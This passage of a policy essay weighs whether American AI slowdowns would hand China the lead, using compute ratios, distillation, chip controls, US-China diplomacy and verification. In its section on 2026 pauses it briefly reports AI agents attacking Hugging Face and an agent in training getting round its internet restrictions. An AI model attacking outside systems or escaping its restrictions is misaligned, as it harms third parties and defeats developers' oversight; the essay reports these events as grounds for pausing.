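### Delayed release

When a regulator or a company holds back a finished model, the developer can keep building the next one. The delay therefore puts the American lead in public models at risk, but it need not shrink the lead in unreleased ones. ChinaTalk argues that even the public lead may survive. If American models come out six months later, Chinese developers start learning from them six months later too, so both countries' public models are delayed by about the same amount.

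A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose China would be 13 months behind the best American model, released or not, if it could copy nothing, and 6.5 months behind if it could copy every model as soon as it was finished. Each month a release is delayed makes the models China copies a month older and puts it another month behind, up to the 13 months it could manage alone. The table gives the resulting American lead in public models. The last column shows the lead if copying contributes nothing and China is 6.5 months behind on its own.

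| Extra delay | Copying is worth 6.5 months | The US has already blocked copying | Copying is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 7 months | 0.5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 1 month | China ahead by 5.5 months |

If copying helps China as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, delaying releases by six months doesn't shorten the US lead in public models, and the lead in unreleased models grows from 6.5 months to 12.5. But a delay can't set China back by more than it gains from copying, so after about six months, each further month of delay shortens the public lead by a month.

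If copying is blocked first, delaying release sets China back no further, because both measures deprive it of the same 6.5 months. Each month of delay then shortens the public lead by a month, as opponents of restraint expect. But the lead would start at 13 months, so a six-month delay would leave the US with about the lead it has today.

The US may be partway to preventing Chinese developers from copying its models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning protects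 less in programming, because the customer has to receive the finished code. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy, and that the government may need broader policies. Even if copiers collect 90% less data, Chinese models could lose much less than 90% of the benefit if the remaining tenth includes the most useful examples.

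The table leaves out two drawbacks of delay. American companies would lose sales, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the customers would go to Chinese rivals. And the longer a model goes unreleased, the more valuable it is to steal, because a thief gets a bigger head start on everyone who has to wait. The case for delay is much weaker if American companies can't keep their models secure.

### Research caps and halts

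Caps on research cost more, since they slow the frontier itself. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast gives an idea of how much slack the US has. It is only one pair of numbers, but 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If that relation holds generally, an American developer with a cap on its research compute would compare with its Chinese counterpart like this:

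| Share of research compute the American developer keeps | Compute advantage | Research speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 29% | None | None |

An American developer could thus give up about 70% of its research compute and still match China's pace. Parrack suggests giving up less, so that the US still uses twice as much compute for research as China does and keeps pulling ahead, while the rest goes to safety, security and deployment.

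A cap that halved research compute would slow the American developer by about 30%, so the developer would lose three to four months of progress over a year. Converting compute to lead gives a similar estimate, since halving compute removes one doubling, or 3.25 to 7.2 months. By that method the US loses those months only once, but if a cap lowers the speed of research for good, the loss grows every year.

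ChinaTalk concluded that the same kind of restriction, including limits on using AI to automate AI research, would reduce the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. It reasons partly that each further gain in capability requires multiplying compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than it might fear. ChinaTalk also thinks the US could combine a cap with delayed release, so that China would have less to copy while American research slowed. It sees these points as support for regulating AI in the US without first reaching an agreement with China.

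The 3.5-to-1 ratio compares companies as they are now, but China could pool its chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough compute in one laboratory to match the American leader. At the time, a leading American training run used about 100,000 chips, a number CSIS thought China could match. In 2025, the AI Futures Project imagined a single Chinese project controlling 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American one controlling 15 to 20%. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and would have to keep half to two-thirds of its research compute to match China's pace. But Hindustan Times reports that America's technology giants each have more computing power than all their Chinese competitors combined, though serving customers takes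 up much of it.

Parrack's comparison of research speeds also leaves out what China gains by copying American models, which may be why the gap in capability had not steadily widened by 2025. If so, China would close in on a US that cut its research to China's speed, helped by American models already on sale. The lead would shrink, perhaps to a month or two, but China would have less to copy as it caught up. Whether it then overtook the US would depend on how well its developers could work without a leader.

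The most extreme restraint is a halt, in which American developers stop training while Chinese developers continue with the chips they would have had anyway. On the same figures as the delay table, China would take between 6.5 months (if older American models remain as useful to it as new ones) and 13 months (if it gets no help) to reach the American frontier. The US would still be ahead after a three-month halt in either case, but probably not after a halt of a year or more if China continued at full speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a halt but proposes laws to pace the frontier and prevent full recursive self-improvement.

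### If AI speeds up its own development

So far a month of lead has counted the same whenever the US loses it, but recursive self-improvement could make the timing matter. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that every month of lead will matter for safety too, because the worst situation is a tight race in which neither side dares to slow down during the most dangerous period.

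To estimate how fast progress might be in that stretch, the AI Futures Project modelled a company with a thousand AI researchers for every human researcher it has now, each as productive as the best humans. Progress would speed up only 25-fold, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. At that rate, a country that entered this phase seven months before its rival would make more than 14 years' worth of progress, at the old speed, before the rival entered it. With a four-month lead, it would make a little over eight. A slowdown that cut the lead from seven months to four would therefore shrink the country's advantage by about six years of progress.

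On this view, restraint now is also badly timed. Today's models are less dangerous than the ones to come, so a slowdown adds little safety and uses up slack the US will need later, when a few months of extra caution might prevent a disaster. Drafting only partly answers this objection, because slowing the leader slows the follower mostly in the early period, when it matters less, and the gap still narrows overall. China may even carry what it has copied into the fast phase. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is becoming able to speed up its own development. MiniMax says one of its models has already helped in its own training.

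I think this is the best argument against early unilateral restraint, and how much weight it deserves depends mainly on whether the US could regain months lost early. If chips set the size of the lead, it could regain most of them, because American companies would keep buying chips during a slowdown and their larger supply would afterwards restore about the same lead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes something close to this. It treats compute as the main limit on progress and ties growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to growth in compute. But its model holds only until a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself without needing more chips. The argument is about that situation, where research could compound and make early losses permanent.

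It is also unclear when "early" ends. Amodei thinks AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If so, it may already be time to use the slack saved for the critical stage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. This avoids using up the lead too soon, but risks recognising too late that a threshold has been crossed. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

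China may have more trouble keeping up in a fast phase. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies accustomed to distilling won't have. The leader might also keep its best models to itself, leaving followers little to copy. That would widen the lead of an unrestrained US, but it would also mean that a cap on American research at that stage would hardly slow China. The reassuring comparison to a speedboat and a water skier would then fail at the stage when a cap would lose the US the most ground.

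The objection changes little for testing rules, which would still give up only 1 to 3% of the US lead. If progress sped up 25-fold, a delay of three to six days would mean losing two and a half to five months of progress at today's pace, but the whole lead would have grown in the same proportion. The objection is far stronger against research caps and halts.

### Chip sales, smuggling and theft

Other policies affect the lead as well, and some of them have much larger effects than any safety rule under discussion. The table takes the Institute for Progress's forecasts of the compute each country would add in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, converts them at the same 3.25 to 7.2 months per doubling, and sets them beside the safety measures:

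| Change | Compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure rules | From 10 times to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Halving American research compute | Falls by half | 3 to 7 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | From 31 times to 10 | 5 to 12 months |
| Permitted sales of advanced chips | From 10 times to about 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last two rows exaggerate the immediate effect because they compare the chips each country adds in one year, not its total stock. The lead would change that much only if the pattern continued for some years. Even so, chip sales would reduce the US lead by something like a hundred times as much as Alexander's testing rules would.

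None of the forecasts matched events in 2026 exactly. In January the US approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million of them would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. So the US avoided the largest loss mainly because of a Chinese decision. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits, smuggled other chips, and rented more in foreign data centres, so the 31-to-1 forecast, which assumed no smuggling, didn't come true either. The 10-to-1 forecast is probably the closest, though Alexander's description of it doesn't include graphics cards or rented chips.

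Enforcement can work when governments try. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November the US also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it lacked chips. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement could turn a slight American lead in 2027 that nearly vanishes by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. It estimates that this enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars, far less than one large data centre.

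Theft can't be expressed as a compute ratio, but it could shrink the American lead more than anything in the table. A country that stole the weights of the best American model would close the whole capability gap at once, though it would still have fewer chips to run the model and build the next one. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while other states can steal or copy so much of it, and cites RAND's 2024 finding that frontier developers were not on course to protect themselves against a state. Parrack argues that pacing would give developers time to do so.

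Better security can also slow research. The AI Futures Project gives the example of moving researchers to an isolated military base and taking away their phones, which would lead many to quit. A US government that did this would accept slower progress in exchange for a lead it could keep. Anyone who supports that tradeoff accepts that slowing down can sometimes protect the lead, and the same reasoning could apply to safety measures that make theft or copying harder.

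### The pauses of 2026

American developers slowed down somewhat for short periods in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, when an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models and then cancelled a planned release. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

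China did not visibly catch up. In September, according to Ahmed, Mozilla put open models three to six months behind the frontier. By late November, Epoch AI was describing a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. In December, 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that the gap grew, but nothing in them suggests that the pauses ended the US lead.

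They are still weak evidence. A pause of a few weeks is too short to show up in measurements that can differ by several months for the same model. The American frontier kept advancing while OpenAI was holding back, because Anthropic released new leading models, and a rival's release can completely hide the time one company loses. The effects of a training pause may also take months to reach the public models that analysts compare. And the US was tightening chip rentals and its defences against distillation in the same months, which would have slowed China regardless of what American developers did.

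Parrack instead concludes that a steadier pace might have avoided the failures and so lost no time. OpenAI did lose time when it had to stop and repair its safeguards, but it would also have lost time by going slowly from the start. No comparable company tried the slower pace, so we can't tell which loss would have been larger.

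## Whether China would use the gap

Premise 2 is that China would keep going while the US held back and use the opening to get ahead. Chinese developers have shown almost no wish to slow down, but a shortage of chips would make it hard for them to take the lead before about 2030. China's president has also asked several times for safety cooperation, which the American president is reluctant to give. The premise is therefore a much stronger objection to restraint by the US alone than to a deal that binds both countries.

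### What China wants

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis who recounts the exchange, concludes that the Communist Party mostly wants specific applications of AI and treats the technology as one major priority among many. The commission could still have been right about China, but it asked Congress to fund a race based on a claim it had not supported.

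Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in and around the Chinese industry for 35 years, thinks the two countries are running different races. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that American companies are chasing AGI while Chinese ones deploy "good enough" AI on a huge scale. ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. China's AI+ Initiative also emphasizes applications. On this reading, China is a fast follower, content to let the Americans pay for discoveries and then catch up cheaply.

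Chinese developers often sound more ambitious. The heads of several companies have said they want to build AGI. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post Zhang translated, wants "the most frontier intelligence" to be open, cheap and available to everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that investors recently valued Moonshot AI at about $50 billion and that DeepSeek had nearly finished raising $12 billion. That money would pay for an attempt at the frontier, even if investors are betting on companies that follow the leaders and charge less.

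The government and the companies can want different things. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as commercial rivals fighting to survive, and says neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. Graylin thinks the best Chinese models are only two to three months behind American ones, much closer than the US government's tests suggest. If that is right, China got that close without a national AGI project, and competition between its companies might still put it in the lead, so Premise 2 could be true without such a project.

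Beijing's decisions about chips are better evidence of its priorities than its strategy papers, because they require it to give something up. For example, it told Chinese companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two years would have had a strong reason to buy. Beijing seems to expect a longer contest, in which a Chinese chip industry matters more than a year or two of faster training. It may also have worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and it gave up less computing power by refusing than it seems, since Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad.

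Public documents can't settle what China intends, because a government with a secret AGI project wouldn't publish a plan for it. A very large project would still be hard to hide completely, since it would need so many chips and so much power. China could also change its intentions much faster than it could build factories. Graylin concedes that the state can still direct private companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pushed some of the leading ones to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Chinese officials wrote their current strategy while the US was ahead and moving fast. If the US slowed down and China had a chance to take the lead, they might change it.

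### What China would need to overtake

A follower can catch up partly by drafting. Once level, it has nothing left to copy, and its speed falls to whatever its own chips and researchers can sustain. That independent pace determines whether China could overtake a slower America and stay ahead:

months to overtake = gap ÷ (China's independent pace − US pace)

The formula expresses both countries' paces as fractions of the normal American pace, and it applies only if China's is higher than the US's. Suppose China is eight months behind and could manage 80% of the normal American pace by itself. If the US slowed to 90%, China would never catch up. If the US slowed to 60%, China would catch up in 40 months, and if the US stopped, it would catch up in 10 months. Copying American models would close some of the gap sooner, but it couldn't put China ahead of them.

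Nobody has measured China's independent pace. If Parrack's estimate of a 1.9-fold American advantage in research speed is right, China's pace would be about 53% of the US pace, and the US could slow to little more than half its current speed without being overtaken.

Chips are China's main constraint. Huawei can design AI chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but American rules stop TSMC from making them. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and the chips perform worse. To catch up fully, SMIC would need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML has built. Even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, Huawei's most advanced server system used about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's for the same performance, according to the AI Futures Project.

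The project forecast in 2025 that China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it became strict. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's chip policy. The Council on Foreign Relations gives an earlier date of 2028 or 2029, but only for matching three million H200s, which would still leave China far behind the US.

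Washington could end China's chip shortage before SMIC does. Trump suggested in November that the US might let China buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same week, his administration began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. It exempted companies headquartered in the US.

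China has plenty of electricity. Graylin says it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. But power is of little use for AI without chips. The AI Futures Project also expects the US to find enough power for its chips in 2027 and 2028. China's advantage in electricity would matter more in the 2030s, if it had the chips by then.

China also has a lot of researchers. About half the world's AI researchers grew up and studied there, by Graylin's count, though many of them work elsewhere. The AI Futures Project argues that even two to four times as much talent would make little difference, because experiments have to wait for compute, and notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. But talent seems to matter somewhat more than that, judging by the project's figures. In its model, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress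 25-fold. If the relation is a power law, doubling the researchers would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling them about 1.9 times, enough to cancel the American advantage in Parrack's estimate. This probably overstates the effect, because every researcher in the model is as good as the best humans alive. The project also doubts that China has such an advantage in talent, since the US recruits from the whole world. The number of human researchers will also matter less as AI does more of the research.

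This makes a short American slowdown much safer than a long one. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI began rapidly improving itself in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028. China would remain short of chips throughout a slowdown of a few months, but a slowdown of several years might delay AI's rapid self-improvement until China had both chips and power. Advocates of a long halt therefore need either strict chip controls that last as long as the halt or an agreement with China.

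### How China might respond

If the US slowed down alone, China would most likely carry on as before. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but the remark is consistent with what Chinese companies are doing.

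Washington also restricted some American models in 2026, which gave China a small opening. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank paper that favours talks with Beijing. The government placed no such limits on Chinese open models, and developers kept releasing them. The restrictions were too brief to show much about how China would respond to a long slowdown.

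There is some evidence that Beijing will accept slower AI progress for the sake of other goals. Its AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, and officials review models before the public can use them. The government has also delayed purchases of chips that Chinese companies could have used. But it did these things to keep political control and build up Chinese suppliers, not in response to American restraint.

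The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party's fear for its own survival might persuade it to do more. The party suppresses anything that threatens its rule, and an AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across the country would do that. President Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that Chinese standards and internet authorities have also warned that AI could go beyond human control. But the party probably believes its own laboratories are under control and worries more about a reckless American one, as the think tank says. Beijing would then want America to slow down but have little reason to slow down itself.

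China might instead speed up because first place had come within reach. There is little direct evidence for this. In the cases people usually cite, China accelerated under American pressure, as when export controls pushed it to develop its own chips faster. Mateusz worries that the American Manhattan Project for AI that the commission recommended would provoke a Chinese one, and so could start the race the commission assumed was already under way. To speed up suddenly, China would also need more compute. Beijing could pool its companies' chips or let them buy H200s in bulk, but Washington could stop the purchases by refusing licences.

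The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay in September is hard to interpret. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", and many Americans say much the same about China.

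But Amodei had proposed a slowdown together with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so Beijing could object to the package without ruling out limits that applied equally to both countries. Chinese state media complained about China's exclusion as well as the slowdown. The state newspaper China Daily called a global safety framework without China "not quite global". A Global Times commentary quoted in TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely.

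Shortly before the essay, Chinese state television published what many observers took to be Beijing's terms for talks. Under these terms, both sides would separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would show, through investigations and outside audits, that any rules bound American companies too. The Center for American Progress considers the demand about American companies mostly met, since several states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The line between security and competition will be harder to agree on, because Washington calls its chip controls a security measure and Beijing calls them an attempt to hold China back.

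### What the two governments have agreed

On 8 September Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in talks with China on AI, dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted them.

They still agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences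 (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Trump said during the same visit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI take major military action on its own.

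The agreement is thin so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

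Nothing announced by early December limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel might help contain an accident, and shared tests might one day help both sides define what to restrict. But China could honour everything it has agreed to and still use an American slowdown to get ahead. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The new chip rules are still in dispute, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

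China has also given up nothing by making Xi's requests for cooperation. The country that is behind gains the most from a slower race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause says China has more reason than America to accept one because it is losing. A sceptic could answer that China would want the pause only while it was losing.

### Conditional restraint and verification

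In that dialogue the supporter proposes a pause that binds both countries, and the opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The joke has some basis in what advocates propose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that none would lose out by agreeing. As Astral Codex Ten points out, he does not ask any country to stop by itself. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the US and China and then other countries.

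Suppose the US offers to restrain its AI development only if China does the same. If China refuses, the US carries on and loses only some diplomatic effort. If China accepts and keeps its word, there is no gap for it to use. Premise 2 is therefore an objection to such an agreement only if China would cheat and get away with it.

Opponents have some excuse for treating every proposal as unilateral. State bills bind companies that operate in America, and Amodei wants companies in democracies to start pacing before any deal with China. Some may also believe that a mutual pause would become unilateral in practice because China would secretly break it. That is a much better objection, but it needs an argument about how long the cheating would go unnoticed.

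A cap on large training runs seems the easiest limit to check, because such runs need a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of chips, which only a few companies make. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue claims that each country could monitor the other's data centres less intrusively than inspectors monitor nuclear sites, but the dialogue gives no details. Any count of chips would be incomplete because of smuggling and the million or so graphics cards that Chinese firms have bought. Inspectors would also have trouble telling whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers, and even more trouble telling how much of a company's research was being done by AI alone. Amodei's possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore be among the hardest rules to verify.

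Verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the American lead allows some time to discover cheating. Suppose both countries agree to work at half the normal American pace, with China eight months behind, and China secretly returns to full pace. It would then gain half a month on the US every month. If the US found out after six months and returned to full pace too, its lead would have fallen to five months. China would catch up only if it went undetected for 16 months.

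The calculation fails if cheating lets China reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. At the 25-fold speed in the AI Futures Project's model, eight months of ordinary progress would take about ten days, so twice-yearly inspections would be useless. A deal would be much easier to verify if it started well before that point or kept both countries from reaching it. China would need good inspections even more than the US, since it has no lead to protect it if the Americans cheat.

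The US could also make its restraint conditional without a treaty. It could slow down, keep testing the best Chinese models, and speed up again if they came within an agreed distance of American ones. The testing is fairly easy now because Chinese companies release most of their leading models for anyone to download. The agreed distance would have to be large enough to allow for the possibility that those companies start keeping their best models to themselves, and for the months an American company might need to get back to full speed.

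### Two Cold War precedents

People who think America exaggerates the Chinese threat can point to the bomber and missile gaps. In the mid-1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, but photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed far fewer. John F. Kennedy then claimed in his 1960 presidential campaign that America was falling behind in missiles. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than America had. The US still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the US by about 1970.

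The fear of falling behind has outlasted the evidence in AI as well. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as about to catch up. Qian suggests that many of them are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But the missile gap is a poor reason to think that China isn't competing at all, because most of the Soviet missiles didn't exist, while anyone can download and test the Chinese models.

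Opponents of restraint have their own precedent in biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for Moscow. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Former Soviet scientists have said their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too.

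This is a serious reason to doubt that China would follow an American example or keep a promise nobody can check. It is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacked. The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. A giant data centre is more like a missile base than a germ laboratory, since it is expensive and visible from above. Better training methods and stolen model weights are easier to hide, as the Soviet germs were.

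The Soviet Union also gained very little from nearly two decades of cheating, because America could still deter it with nuclear weapons. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain far more if premise 3 is right about how decisive an AI lead would be.

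## Whether being ahead gives decisive advantage

Premise 3 is that being ahead at the critical time gives decisive advantage. A lead in AI is worth having, and if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. It is much less clear that such a gap would let one country control another with nuclear weapons.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough power for complete world domination. People who want the US to race rarely use the term. Mateusz collects the phrases they use instead, including "robust military superiority", from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, because Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want American values to prevail everywhere.

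The phrases describe different amounts of power, though. Amodei's military superiority was half of a plan in which a coalition of democracies would also share the benefits of AI with any country that joined, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same offer. A coalition that could dominate the world would not need to make that offer. Aschenbrenner's phrase is closer to Bostrom's. Commercial leadership is much weaker than any of these, since a country that sells the most AI grows richer but can't give orders to other governments.

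Mateusz also separates the claim that an AI could in principle give a superpower this kind of advantage from the claim that the US could build one soon enough to justify the effort. The first is hard to rule out because nobody knows the limits of AI. The second needs evidence about dates, costs and what rivals would do in the meantime. An opponent of restraint has to defend a slightly different claim, that China could gain such an advantage in the time American restraint gave it.

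China could do a lot of harm with an AI lead that falls short of a decisive advantage. It might seize Taiwan or force concessions from its neighbours. But the US would be justified in accepting less risk from racing to prevent these harms than to prevent Chinese world domination.

### From months to a gap in capability

A lead in months has to turn into a gap in capability before it can turn into anything else. Suppose capability, on some measure, doubles every four months. A follower seven months behind is then behind by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If progress sped up until capability doubled every month, and the follower was still seven months behind, the factor would be 2^7, or 128. In general:

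capability gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The bottom row shows a 12-month lead, the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the US could secure with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The table also shows why some people worry so much about losing a few months. Cutting the lead from seven months to four shrinks the capability gap from 3.4 times to 2 times if capability doubles every four months, and from 128 times to 16 times if it doubles every month.

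None of these numbers measures power. If capability means the length of task a model can finish, a factor of 128 is the difference between one hour of work and 16 working days. That would matter a great deal, but we can't infer from it how many drones either country has. The factor also depends on the scale, because a gap that is a ratio in task length is a difference in points on Epoch's index.

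The figure of 128 also depends on the lag staying at seven months while progress speeds up. This would happen if each country's own AI sped up its progress and China reached every stage seven months after the US. If both countries sped up at the same time, perhaps because they shared methods, the lag would probably shrink and the gap in capability might not grow.

Even a huge gap of this kind might not last. If the leader ran into limits, a follower on the same path would reach them seven months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026) similarly argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. Amodei (2026), however, fears in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage" and become hard to catch.

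### Whether self-improvement is compounding

The most careful attempt to settle this with data comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or chips. Each gain in capability would have to produce enough extra research to make the next gain come faster. In their model, this happens when:

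return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1. From Epoch's data on models and compute, they estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The response of research to capability must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

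In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives the best available estimate of the productivity gain per point, about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16). The total gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

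Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were estimating their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% a point.

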